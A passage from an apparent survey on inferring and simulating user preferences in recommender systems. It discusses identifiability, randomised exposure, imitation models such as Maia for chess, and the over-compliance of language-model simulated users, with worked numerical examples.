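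Take the man who is trying to give up gambling and who clicks on football odds most evenings. At least four accounts predict exactly the same clicks:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To click on odds | He does what he wants |
| Not to click on odds | He does the opposite of what he wants |
| Nothing in particular | He clicks on odds regardless |
| To give up gambling | He mostly does what he wants, but gives in when he is tired |

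Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. They show that preferring the simplest account doesn't help either. A program can produce any of the first three accounts from a record of his behaviour with a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as any account could be. The second is about as simple as the first because it only reverses the sign of both parts. The fourth is more complex because it needs extra facts about when he gives in and how badly.

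(The proof that the silly accounts are simple depends on using a reasonable programming language to measure simplicity. That sensible accounts are more complicated is a conjecture, which they support with evidence about how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They note that people judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Asking the man what he wants is a reasonable way to get them, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that what people say about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

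Carroll and colleagues' method assumes that people are more likely to choose what they prefer. This choice rule excludes the second and third accounts, but it also excludes the fourth, so the network would model the man as liking odds and would predict his clicks correctly. Comparing candidate rules by how well they predict held-out choices can't reveal the problem, because accounts that predict the same choices get the same score.

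A milder version of the problem arises even among sensible choice rules. Under the usual logistic rule, the probability of choosing one of two items depends on the gap in their appeal multiplied by a number $\beta$, which is higher for people who follow their tastes more strictly. A gap of 1 and a $\beta$ of 2 give the preferred item a probability of 88%. If this rises to 98% a year later, the product has doubled from 2 to 4. The person's taste may have become twice as strong, or they may now follow the same taste twice as strictly. A study of whether feeds make people's tastes more extreme would conclude that this person's taste had become more extreme if it assumed $\beta$ was constant, and that it hadn't changed if it assumed the taste was constant. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by making all preferences equally strong and supplying $\beta$, which nobody could do for real users.

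### Following a taste or creating it

Clicks can look much the same whether a feed follows someone's tastes or creates them. Suppose everyone sees one cookery video a day. Half of the users are keen on cookery and click 80% of the time, the other half click 20% of the time, and nobody's tastes change. Of the people who click on the first video, four in five are keen, so 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them click on the second. Of those who pass on the first, only 32% click on the second. This gap exists only because keen users were more likely to click on the first video, though it looks as if the first click made people keener.

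Now suppose that all users start out alike, with a 50% chance of clicking. Clicking on the first video raises a user's chance to 68%, and passing on it lowers the chance to 32%. After two clicks in a row, the chance is 76%. Each rate matches the click rate in the first population after the same history. The two populations therefore produce the same log, however long it runs, even though clicks change nobody in the first and cause every difference between users in the second.

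People may keep choosing the same things because their tastes differ in stable ways, which economists call heterogeneity, or because past choices change later ones, which they call state dependence. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem of telling these apart to the economist James Heckman's work in 1981. Descriptions of how engagement changes over time can't settle which explanation is right. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports 1,554 sustained patterns of interest drawn from about a million real engagement events. In 77% of these patterns people kept returning to the same category, and in 13% their engagement faded. The 77% figure is consistent with stable tastes, with feeds that reinforce tastes, and with feeds that keep offering whatever people clicked on before.

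To separate the explanations, a researcher has to change whether people click without changing the people. In the cookery example, the platform could show a random half of users a dull thumbnail for the first video, so that only 25% of them click on it. If users already differ in taste and clicking has no effect, 50% of this group will still click on the second video. If clicking creates the taste, and skipping a video with a dull thumbnail has the same effect as skipping one with a good thumbnail, the figure falls to 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.32 = 41%.

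### Two models and one log

In the next example, under model A, a group of users clicks on 60% of the sport items they see, whatever else is in the feed. Under model B, their click rate on sport is 20% plus half of sport's share of the feed. In the log, sport's share is always 80%, so model B also predicts 20% + 40% = 60%, and both models fit perfectly. If the share fell to 20%, model A would still predict 60%, but model B would predict 20% + 10% = 30%.

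More of the same data wouldn't help, and a log in which different people see different shares of sport may be worse, because it can lead to a confident wrong answer. Suppose model A is right about everyone, but click rates are fixed at 60% for some people and 30% for others. A recommender that targets well might show the first group 80% sport and the second 20%. A plot of click rates against shares would then show exactly the line that model B predicts, even though no one's click rate depends on the feed.

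Randomised exposure solves this by breaking the connection between people's tastes and what they see. Suppose the platform assigns 1,000 of the original users to a feed with 80% sport and another 1,000 to a feed with 60%, and records each person's response to one sport item:

| Share of sport, assigned at random | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |

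With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points would be easy to detect. If the platform varied the share only between 80% and 78%, model B would predict a gap of one point, and detecting it as clearly would take about 100 times as many people.

The gap could appear even if tastes haven't changed. People may click on more sport in a sport-heavy feed because there is less else to click on, which would be an effect of the choice rule. The platform could check by giving both groups the same slates after the test. If the gap vanishes at once, that suggests people were responding to what surrounded each item, whereas a lasting gap suggests that something in them changed. The slates have to be identical because the recommender will have learned different things about the two groups and would otherwise continue to show them different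 items.

### When the policy changes

The experiment with 80% and 60% can reject model A, but the charity asked about 20%. Model B's forecast of 30% assumes that the same straight line continues far below the lowest value in the data. Learned models have this problem too, and it is harder to notice because their inputs are whole histories.

The simulated data of Carroll and colleagues show how easily logs can miss the histories that a new policy would produce. In half of their histories, the recommender picked among slates whose content centred on one of 36 directions. If it picked independently at each step, as they seem to describe, the probability that all ten slates centred within 60 degrees of a given direction was (13/36)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 26,500. The training set held only about 3,750 histories generated this way. A policy that keeps pushing in one direction therefore produces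 histories that are almost certainly absent from the training set, which may be one reason the network underestimated how much the engagement-maximising recommender would change people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem but hope that real logs will come from enough different policies for the network to generalise.

Even with perfect coverage, a further difficulty remains, known as the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised forecasting the effects of a new government policy from relationships observed under the old one. People take the policy into account when they decide what to do, so the relationships can change with it. The critique applies directly to recommenders. In the music experiment by Cen and others, people gave fewer likes after the researchers told them that listening time mattered more, although the songs were still random.

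Suppose a platform starts treating every replay as a request for similar videos. A model trained on old logs will predict that people keep replaying the videos they enjoy, but some will stop once they notice what replays do. Their tastes haven't changed, and they would still replay the same videos under the old rules. Their choice rule changed because it depends partly on what they think their clicks will do.

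Logs from many policies help here only if people knew how the policies differed. The other remedy is to model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as what people enjoy and how they form beliefs about the algorithm. This again means modelling users as strategic, as in the last section.

### What studies of real platforms can estimate

The best large-scale example of learning changing preferences from real logs comes from Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, used 35 days of viewing data from about two million American users in early 2025, with a catalogue of roughly 7,000 titles. Their model is similar to that of Carroll and colleagues. It takes the titles a person has watched as input, summarises them as a current preference state, and uses a logistic choice rule to predict what the person watches that day, if anything. It also gives each title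 a bonus when Netflix recommends it.

To separate the bonus from people's tastes, Zielnicki and colleagues compare users whom the recommender had reason to treat alike. They argue that any remaining differences in what these users were shown come from the random exploration that Netflix uses for learning. This exploration also leads some people to watch things they otherwise wouldn't, so their later choices give some evidence about state dependence. The argument fails if the recommender acts on information that the model lacks, but they obtained similar estimates from a subset of data in which they had deliberately randomised the recommendations.

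They then checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category of titles and less of the others. When a title gets less exposure and loses viewers, some of those viewers switch to other titles and some watch nothing. The model's predictions of where the viewing went had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results. This is strong evidence that the model captures which titles people substitute for each other, but the comparison doesn't test whether watching something permanently changes a person's tastes.

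The study also measures how much a raw log can overstate the influence of recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely a user is to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the gap to selection, because Netflix recommends the title to users who were more likely to watch it anyway. Another 6.8% is the effect that the recommendation would have on an average user, and the remaining 41.9% arises because recommendations have more effect on the users Netflix picks. Attributing the whole gap to influence would therefore overstate that influence by a factor of about two.

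The split between the last two figures depends partly on the assumed choice rule. The model gives a title the same bonus for every user, but under a logistic rule it has more effect on users who are already fairly interested. A bonus that raises one user's chance of choosing the title from 1% to 3% would raise another's from 20% to 43%.

For a study of agency, the model's main limitation is that only titles people watched can change the preference state. If someone scrolls past a trailer every evening for a month, the model can't represent them liking the title more or tiring of it as a result. It therefore can't be used to test for mere exposure, however much data Netflix adds.

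*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows why a lasting effect may not be a change in the user. In 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use with clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these clips higher for a random group of users until each user had received one. During the campaign, late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% relative to the control group, and it was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

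The feed had changed as well, so the hours of use alone can't show that the clips changed people's habits. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the group's recommendations contained about 3.9% more gaming videos and 2.4% fewer videos about books than the control group's, in relative terms. Luo and colleagues think that the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked, and that their reactions to the clips corrected its estimates of tastes they already had.

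To examine this, they split what people play into what the recommender offers and the fraction of those offers that people play. The offers clearly shifted, but the fraction played also rose in almost every category. That rise could mean that people's tastes changed or that the recommender was now picking better videos within each category, and the category totals don't distinguish these. Records of which individual videos the platform offered would help, especially if it had also shown both groups some identical slates after the campaign.

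Most published data fall well short of this. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) uses film ratings to fit a model in which preferences depend on past choices. It trains the model on each user's 11th to 15th choices and tests it on the next five, treating every film a user watched and rated as a choice between two groups of films. A rating history can support this kind of prediction, but it doesn't record what else the person could have picked or why the film was offered.

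A log used to estimate how preferences change should record every item shown, the probability with which the recommender chose each slate, the version of the recommender, and when people closed the app. Dated records of changes to settings may be even more valuable for studying agency, because they show people trying to alter their own feeds.

Even a platform's own researchers may lack complete records of how users' interests changed and what users saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audits a news app from the inside, using six months of logs and 1,583 user profiles. The profiles include interests that users maintain themselves, but the app stores only the latest version, and the recommendation logs don't cover every item that people may have seen. If one reader removed football from her interests in March and another never listed it, their profiles in June would not show this difference.

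## Imitating people with chess models and language models

A researcher who only wants to know what people will do next can leave preferences out of the model. Imitation means training a model on records of people's situations and actions until it predicts their next action, without saying what they want. The model gives every available action $a$ a probability in each situation $s$, and training adjusts its internal numbers $\theta$ to raise the probabilities of the actions that people took:

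$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This sidesteps one of the problems in the last section. The four accounts of the man who clicks on football odds all predict the same clicks, so a single imitation model covers all four. For the same reason, the model can't tell anyone whether he wants to click. Imitation suits questions about actions, such as whether people close an app at the time they planned, as long as the study records the plan separately. (Like any model fitted to logs, an imitation model can still be wrong about a policy that the logs don't cover.)

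### Predicting chess moves

The chess website Lichess records every position its players faced, every move they made and how long they took. Each player also has a rating, on a scale where a 200-point advantage means an expected score of 75%. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used these records to train Maia, a chess program that predicts what a person will play instead of looking for the best move. Maia has the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, but it learns from human games, while AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Maia's nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, were each trained on 12 million games. The tests covered about 500,000 positions at each rating level, excluding opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

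Chess websites have long offered beginners a weakened opponent by limiting how far ahead a strong engine can look. Weakened versions of the engine Stockfish predicted only 33–41% of human moves, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. Leela, an open-source copy of AlphaZero, reached 46% at best. Versions of Maia, each trained on games by players of similar rating, predicted between 46% and 52.9%, and each did best on players close to that rating. So a program can lose as often as a weak player while choosing different moves. A user model could likewise match people's total watch time while getting most of their choices wrong.

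Letting Maia search ahead, as strong engines do, lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia also predicted blunders, moves that players presumably didn't want to make, better than Leela did. An imitation model of a feed's users should similarly reproduce the clicks they regret, but there is nothing like a chess engine to identify those clicks.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from games of 2022:

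| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia, in the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-3, Allie and GPT-3.5 had access to earlier moves, while Maia and Maia-2 had only the current board. In the 2020 study, adding the preceding moves improved predictions by about 3 points, so this access could explain a good part of the improvement. The best prediction for a given board can depend on what the player was planning, just as the best prediction for a given slate of recommendations can depend on what the user was planning.

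Nobody knows how close 57% is to the best possible score, because people don't always make the same choice in the same situation. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that move accuracy misses this natural variability. Suppose a player in a certain position plays move A 60% of the time and move B 40%. A model that always plays A matches the player 60% of the time. A model that plays A and B in the right proportions is the better imitation, but it matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. In a simulation that runs for many steps, the first model would never play B, so the simulation would leave out everything that follows from B. A researcher should therefore score the probabilities that a model gives to people's actual choices, and draw simulated choices from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest.

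### One player at a time

Maia predicts the moves of a typical player at a given rating. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) modelled individual players by taking the Maia version for players rated 1900 and training a separate copy on each person's games. These personal models predicted their players' moves over 4 percentage points more accurately on average than Maia did, and the improvement covered both good moves and blunders. The researchers had expected individual differences to be too faint for the extra training to help much.

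The personal models could also identify people. Given one player's moves from 100 games, the method picked the right player out of 400 candidates 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. It could also identify players from their mistakes alone, and it was about as accurate when given only the later parts of games. That last result matters because many players repeat the same openings, and *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) notes that opening moves alone can identify a player. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) reports 87.6% accuracy, also from 100 games, with 10,000 candidates whom its model had not seen in training.

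A model can reach a figure like 98% without modelling the person very well, because small differences are enough. If a player makes about 30 moves in a game, 100 games contain 3,000 moves. Over that many moves, chance shifts a model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so an advantage of four points is easy to detect. The same model still gets a large share of the individual moves wrong. Simulating a feed depends on predicting a person's next choice, which is much harder than identifying them from thousands of choices.

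Personal models also need a lot of data. *Matilda* (2026) and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) both say the original method needs about 5,000 games per player. With around 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia often did better than the personal model. At 30 moves a game, 5,000 games is 150,000 decisions. Someone who reacts to or scrolls past 200 items a day would need about two years to produce as many, and their tastes could change several times in that time.

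*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduces the number of games needed to imitate a player to 20 by using what its model has learned from other players. The model first learns a description of each of a set of prototype players, who have about 2,500 games each. It then matches a new player to the prototypes, starts with a description based on that match, and adjusts it to the new player's games. A recommender study could treat new users the same way. However, users unlike any of the prototypes would at first look more typical than they are, and they may be the ones whose options a feed narrows most.

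### What a model of a player leaves out

McIlroy-Young and colleagues selected chess players whose ratings had stayed fairly stable. They set aside each player's games from the final month and split the rest at random between training and testing, mixing games from different years. These choices make sense for learning a style, but a study of agency is usually about how someone changes, and a model trained this way averages over the change. For example, if a listener moved from jazz to folk over three years, the model would represent them as liking a bit of both.

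*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. Maia therefore can't distinguish a player who chooses a quiet opening from one who plays it out of habit, unless the two play differently afterwards.

Most of the tests also start from positions that real people reached. When a model runs in a loop, its own choices lead to the next situation, so a small error can take it somewhere no real person would have gone. *Amadeus* (2026) addresses this by withholding every game that a group of players played against each other, training a model of each player on their other games, letting the models play each other, and comparing those games with the withheld ones. A similar test for recommenders would withhold everything that certain users did under one recommender policy, then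 run models of those users against that policy. *In the Mirror* instead proposes having people play against models of themselves.

### Language models as simulated users

A chess player has at most a few dozen sensible moves in any position, and the board shows nearly everything that matters to the choice. But people on a feed respond to headlines, jokes and news that didn't exist when the researcher collected the training data. A language model can read all of these, so many researchers now use one as a simulated user, a program that acts in place of a person. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed papers on recommenders that use language-model agents and found that the share using agents to simulate users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025.

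A simulated user of this kind typically has three parts besides the language model. The profile describes the person in text, with details such as their age, their job and the films they like. The memory stores what has happened so far, often as a summary. The action module lists what the simulated user may do and turns the model's text into one of those actions. *Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known examples. Agent4Rec has these three modules, and its simulated users view items, rate them and give feedback. RecAgent has several simulated users, who can also chat and post messages to each other.

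At each step, the program sends the language model the profile, the relevant memories, the slate and the list of actions. The model replies with a choice and usually a reason. The program carries out the choice, adds it to the memory and requests the next slate.

The researcher therefore makes two decisions that matter a great deal for agency. The first is which actions to list, since no simulated user will ever leave if "close the app" isn't an option. The second is how the memory works. In most such programs the language model itself doesn't change during the run, so the user's tastes can change only through the text. If the memory includes "you enjoyed four football clips today", the model will probably choose more football tomorrow, but if it keeps only the original profile, the user's tastes will hardly change. Either design creates a form of preference dynamics whose rate nobody has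 measured in people.

The reasons a language model gives are text it has generated, like the rest of its output, so they may be poor evidence about motives. They are tempting to use because a log of clicks contains no reasons. A study of 25 language models by Taubenfeld and others found that the models' descriptions of their own dispositions did not predict how they ranked on actual behaviour.

### Simulated customers and real purchases

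Most tests of simulated users compare them with paid volunteers who play a role. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out a weakness in this comparison. A volunteer told to book a flight can be patient or rude about it, but never decides not to fly. If agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them, assigning volunteers a goal removes their chance to form their own.

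Chen instead used 2,790 real conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's automated sales agent and parents looking for partners for their adult children. In 793 cases the parent paid. The test stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each, where a language model was given the parent's profile and the conversation so far and wrote the parent's next message. Another language model rated the real and simulated messages on the same five-stage scale, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The table gives the average difference between the ratings, which is positive where the simulated parent was closer to buying.

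| Simulator | Parents who never paid | Parents who later paid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with a profile | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek with a profile | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude with a profile, told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

Among parents who never paid, 25% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the messages Claude wrote in their place. In 22% of the real messages and 40% of Claude's, the parent was seriously considering buying. For example, Claude asked about the price where a real parent had written "busy".

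Chen's main measure is the gap in the last column. The instruction to feel free to lose interest nearly removed the overall bias but left the gap almost unchanged, and Chen concludes that better prompts can't fix the problem. That doesn't follow, because even a perfect simulator would show a gap, since real customers know things about their own intentions that they haven't yet written down. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, but one has privately lost interest and is about to write "busy" (stage 0), while the other is about to ask about the price (stage 3). A simulator that has only the conversation can do no better than produce each reply half the time, for an average of 1.5. That is 1.5 stages too high for the first parent and 1.5 too low for the second, which makes a gap of 3.

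A fairer check is the average error across the real mix of customers, 72% of whom never paid. For Claude with only a profile, it is 0.72 × 0.40 + 0.28 × 0.09 ≈ +0.31, so that simulator is too compliant. For the instructed version, it is 0.72 × 0.10 − 0.28 × 0.19 ≈ +0.02, about what a perfect simulator would get. The study is good evidence that simulated customers are too compliant by default, but it doesn't establish whether a sentence in the prompt would be enough to correct this.

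Another of Chen's results, which doesn't depend on how the conversations ended, shows how an average can hide errors that matter. After a sales pitch, real parents considered the purchase in 45% of their messages, while simulated parents did so in 75%. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. So the uninstructed simulator reacts too favourably to sales pressure in particular, and a company that tested its sales tactics on it would learn to pitch harder. Chen didn't report this comparison for the instructed simulator, where it would be most useful.

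The study also can't support the claim in its title. Every test point was a moment when the real parent had written something, so the study compares reluctant messages with keen ones and doesn't cover when a person stops replying.

### Do simulated people vary as much as real ones?

Simulated users may each behave plausibly but, as a group, not resemble a real population. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators for this using 10,000 conversations between real people and an AI assistant, half about coding and half about writing. They had a language model extract each person's goal, then gave it to a simulator, which talked to an assistant. Another language model described how each user, real or simulated, had behaved, including how fully they explained their request and how they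 reacted to the answers. They sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups are spread over the clusters in the same proportions. Two groups of real users with similar goals scored 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246, about nine times the difference between real groups. On writing, the best score was 0.411, by a small model trained to imitate users. (That model had learned partly from the same collection of conversations, so its score may flatter it.)

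Simulators came fairly close to people in what they asked for and what background they gave. They differed more in style and in what each message did in the conversation, such as confirming something or asking for more. Bigger models weren't reliably better. A mixture of two simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either simulator alone, so combining simulators is an easy way to improve a simulated population. An important weakness of the comparison is that the simulated users talked to a newer assistant than the real users had, so part of the measured gap may be a reaction to different answers.

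A simpler task gives a similar result. In a first-click test, people look at a picture of a website or app and click where they would go to complete a task, such as activating a membership. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, collected 12 such studies from working designers, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks, and had GPT-4.1 predict how a population like the participants would click. (The researchers are affiliated with a company that sells tools for user testing.)

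| | Real people | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Different elements clicked per task, on average | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Spread of clicks, from 0 (all on one element) to 1 (even) | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The element GPT-4.1 clicked most was also real people's favourite in 71% of tasks, but its overall distribution of clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53%. It usually gave nearly all the clicks to one element that matched the wording of the task. It often missed people's second or third most popular choice, and it clicked on elements that none of them had used. Kuric and colleagues also tried making the sampling less random, simulating one person at a time from an individual profile, and using the newer GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning, but none of these changes made the clicks much more realistic.

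A designer who only wants to know where most people will click might accept 71%, but it isn't good enough for a study of narrowing. Such a study measures variety, and the simulated population has too little of it before the recommender does anything. Suppose real users of a feed follow nine topics and a new policy reduces this to five. Simulated users who follow five topics from the start may show no loss, because the simulation leaves out the minority whose interests the new policy would neglect.

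### Users who never decline

Excess compliance does more damage in research on agency than in most other uses of simulated users. A study would usually measure a loss of the ability to decline as a fall in how often people decline. In this made-up example, a platform is considering a new feed, and people have said in advance when they plan to stop:

| Share who stop when they planned to | Current feed | New feed | Measured loss |
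|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Simulated users who rarely stop | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| Simulated users who stop at random 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | none |

Simulated users who almost never stop make the new feed look harmless, because it can hardly reduce their stopping any further. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users are the extreme case, since they had to choose something from every slate. Making simulated users leave more often isn't enough to fix this. Those in the last row match real people perfectly on the current feed, so they would pass a test on that feed alone. But their stopping doesn't depend on what they see, so they can't show that the new feed makes stopping harder.

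Compliance can also distort a study's findings about control over the feed and changing tastes. A simulated user who accepts whatever comes first will seldom try the controls, so expected reachability will look low even when the controls are good. And if the memory records each accepted item as a taste, the user's tastes will follow the recommender closely, and the study will find strong influence that the simulator produced. So although compliance hides harm to people's ability to decline, it can also make a feed look worse than it is.

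Chen summarises other evidence that this is a general problem. One study compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the same roles on customer-service tasks, and found the simulators too cooperative and too alike, with little realistic frustration. In ConvApparel, a Google dataset of 4,146 conversations with shopping assistants, some of the assistants were deliberately bad. Simulated shoppers still differed from real ones, even though the researchers told them to quit if they became too annoyed. This design is worth copying because it tests whether simulated users get as fed up with a bad recommender as people do.

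A likely cause is the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. This training rewards patience and cooperation, and Chen argues that it includes very few examples of how people lose interest. Mehri and colleagues found limited evidence consistent with this in a preliminary test on writing, where a raw model behaved more like real users than the assistant built from it. If this result holds up, researchers should consider raw models, or models trained on the behaviour of real users, before spending weeks on prompts.

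High accuracy on individual choices doesn't remove the problem either. Hullman and others calculate that a language model can predict 90% of people's answers correctly and still bias a study's estimates by around 30%, if its errors go in the same direction. An overly compliant simulator makes errors of this kind. Suppose 50% of people decline an offer on feed A and 40% on feed B. The simulator predicts everyone's choice correctly on feed A, but on feed B, where the offer is pushier, it wrongly predicts that another 20% of people accept. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its estimated decline rates are 50% on A and 20% on B, a difference of 30 points when the real one is 10.

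When a simulated user and a person disagree, the simulator may not be at fault. In *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) outline a way to find the cause, which relies on keeping the profile, the task instructions and a full trace of every run, including which model produced it. A mismatch may come from a vague profile, loose instructions, chance, or a volunteer who interpreted the role differently. They also warn that a single comparison between a person and an agent can help find faults but doesn't validate a simulator.

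### A loop that did not favour popular items

Researchers can check simulated users against popularity bias, a known effect in real feedback loops. When a recommender learns from clicks, popular items tend to become more popular because they appear more often and so collect more clicks. Cai and colleagues built a loop between two language-model agents and found that popular items didn't become more popular.

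In their set-up, one agent recommends and the other plays the user. The recommending agent has a person's history and a list of 20 items, made up of the item the person actually chose next and 19 random ones. It suggests one item and gives a reason. The user agent has the same history and a conventional recommender's score for how well the item fits. It answers yes or no and gives a reason. If the answer is no, both agents store the exchange in memory and try again, for up to four rounds.

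This improved the recommendations. On data from the music site Last.fm, a conventional model picked the right artist out of 20 for 29% of users. A recommending agent with access to that model reached 32%, and the full loop reached 38%. Across all tests, the full loop improved on the recommending agent alone by an average of 11.5%.

The user agent was still quick to approve. When a person had really chosen only two of the 20 items it judged, between 37% and 44% of the items it approved were real choices, depending on the dataset. Cai and colleagues noticed that without the loop, the user agent had a strong tendency to treat people as liking everything in some of the tests. (People may also like some items that they never chose, so the true figures are probably somewhat better.)

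To test for popularity bias, they sorted the Last.fm artists into the most popular 20%, the next 30% and the remaining half. From the second round on, the loop recommended more of the less popular artists than in the first. They read this as a sign of robustness, since real feedback loops often do the opposite.

But the set-up leaves out what makes popular items more popular in a real loop. All the rounds belong to a single recommendation for a single person. Nobody retrains the recommender on the user agent's answers, so an approval doesn't affect anyone's next slate. The researchers choose the 20 items in advance, mostly at random, so popular artists get no extra exposure. Refusals could even have caused the shift, because if the recommending agent starts with a well-known artist and the user agent rejects it, the next suggestion will often be someone less known. Even perfectly realistic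 users would not have produced popularity bias under these conditions, so the result is not evidence that the loop is robust or that the simulated users are realistic.

The score in the user agent's instructions is another problem for anyone reusing this design to study influence, because it comes from the same type of model that made the suggestions in the popularity test. The simulated person's taste is therefore partly a recommender's estimate, so it is hardly independent of the type of system whose influence is being studied.

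A more informative version would give many simulated users lists of recommendations from one recommender, retrain it on their choices and repeat this over many rounds. It should first simulate a platform where researchers have already measured popularity bias among real users. If the bias didn't appear in the simulation, an obvious possible explanation would be that the simulated users were unrealistic. Reproducing the bias would be only modest evidence that they were realistic, because users who click on whatever comes first would produce it too.

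## Running the loop and measuring what happens to agency

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, uses about the simplest loop in which users' choices change what the recommender learns. It tests whether methods for promoting less popular items keep working over time, and finds that they can if someone tunes them well. At each step, the program retrains the recommender on all the ratings and gives every user 30 recommendations. Each user picks one at random and rates it, usually close to 4 out of 5, and the program adds the new ratings to the data.

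These simulated users have no tastes and like whatever they pick, so they have no agency to lose. A study of agency needs a fuller user model, but it can use the same loop.

### The order of work

1. Fix the recommender policies to compare, including a reference policy. A 20-point rise in someone's interest in sport means little unless one knows what would have happened under a different policy.
2. Choose the measures before running anything. With enough measures, every policy will look bad on at least one.
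3. Set the users' starting preferences and histories, from real logs if possible.
4. Set how often the recommender retrains and how long the simulation lasts.
5. Run each policy several times with different random draws.
6. Repeat all of this with other user models that fit the available data about as well.
7. Report the spread across runs separately from the spread across user models.

The earlier made-up example of someone whose interest is 30% sport can show how much steps 4 and 6 matter. The reference policy always shows 30% sport. The new policy estimates the person's interest correctly whenever it retrains, then shows 10 percentage points more sport than that. As before, the person's interest either moves a tenth of the gap towards the feed each week, stays put, or moves a tenth of the gap away. After 20 weeks, the person's interest in sport is:

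| User model | Never retrained | Retrained every four weeks | Retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the feed | 39% | 47% | 50% |
| Doesn't move | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Moves away from the feed | 0% | 7% | 10% |

Under the reference policy, interest stays at 30% in every case. In the first row, a recommender that never retrains keeps showing 40% sport, so the person's interest can't go above 40%. With weekly retraining, the share of sport in the feed stays above the person's interest, so their interest keeps rising. A five-week simulation would hardly show this difference, because interest would then be 34% without retraining and 35% with it.

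With weekly retraining, the effect of the new policy ranges from a 20-point rise to a 20-point fall, depending on the user model. Repeating the run a thousand times with one user model would not reveal this, because repeated runs only show how much the result varies by chance if that model is right.

When researchers measure an outcome such as how concentrated people's choices are, they need to count each run as a single observation, even if it has a million users. All the users in a run share one recommender, so an item that becomes popular early by chance affects everyone.

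### Restaurants and bars in New York

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, ran a full loop for apps that suggest places to go. They used Foursquare check-ins by 1,083 people at 23,459 New York venues in 2012 and 2013. They trained recommenders on the first 210 days and simulated the other 94.

For each real visit in those 94 days, the simulated person goes to a venue of the same category, such as a restaurant. With a probability called the adoption rate, they follow the recommender, which ranks suitable venues nearby. Otherwise they choose for themselves, by a rule that earlier researchers had fitted to data on how people move around. Someone who has been to $S$ places tries a new one with probability

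$$p = 0.6 \times S^{-0.21}$$

and otherwise returns to an old one, most often a favourite. Someone who has been to 50 places tries a new one about 26% of the time. Every week, the recommender retrains on the real visits and all the simulated ones so far.

Mauro and colleagues compared seven recommenders at adoption rates from 0 to 100%, running each combination five times. The reference was 0% adoption, where everyone chooses for themselves. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all venues get equally many visits and close to 1 if a few venues get nearly all the visits. They calculated it for each person's visits and for the whole population's visits.

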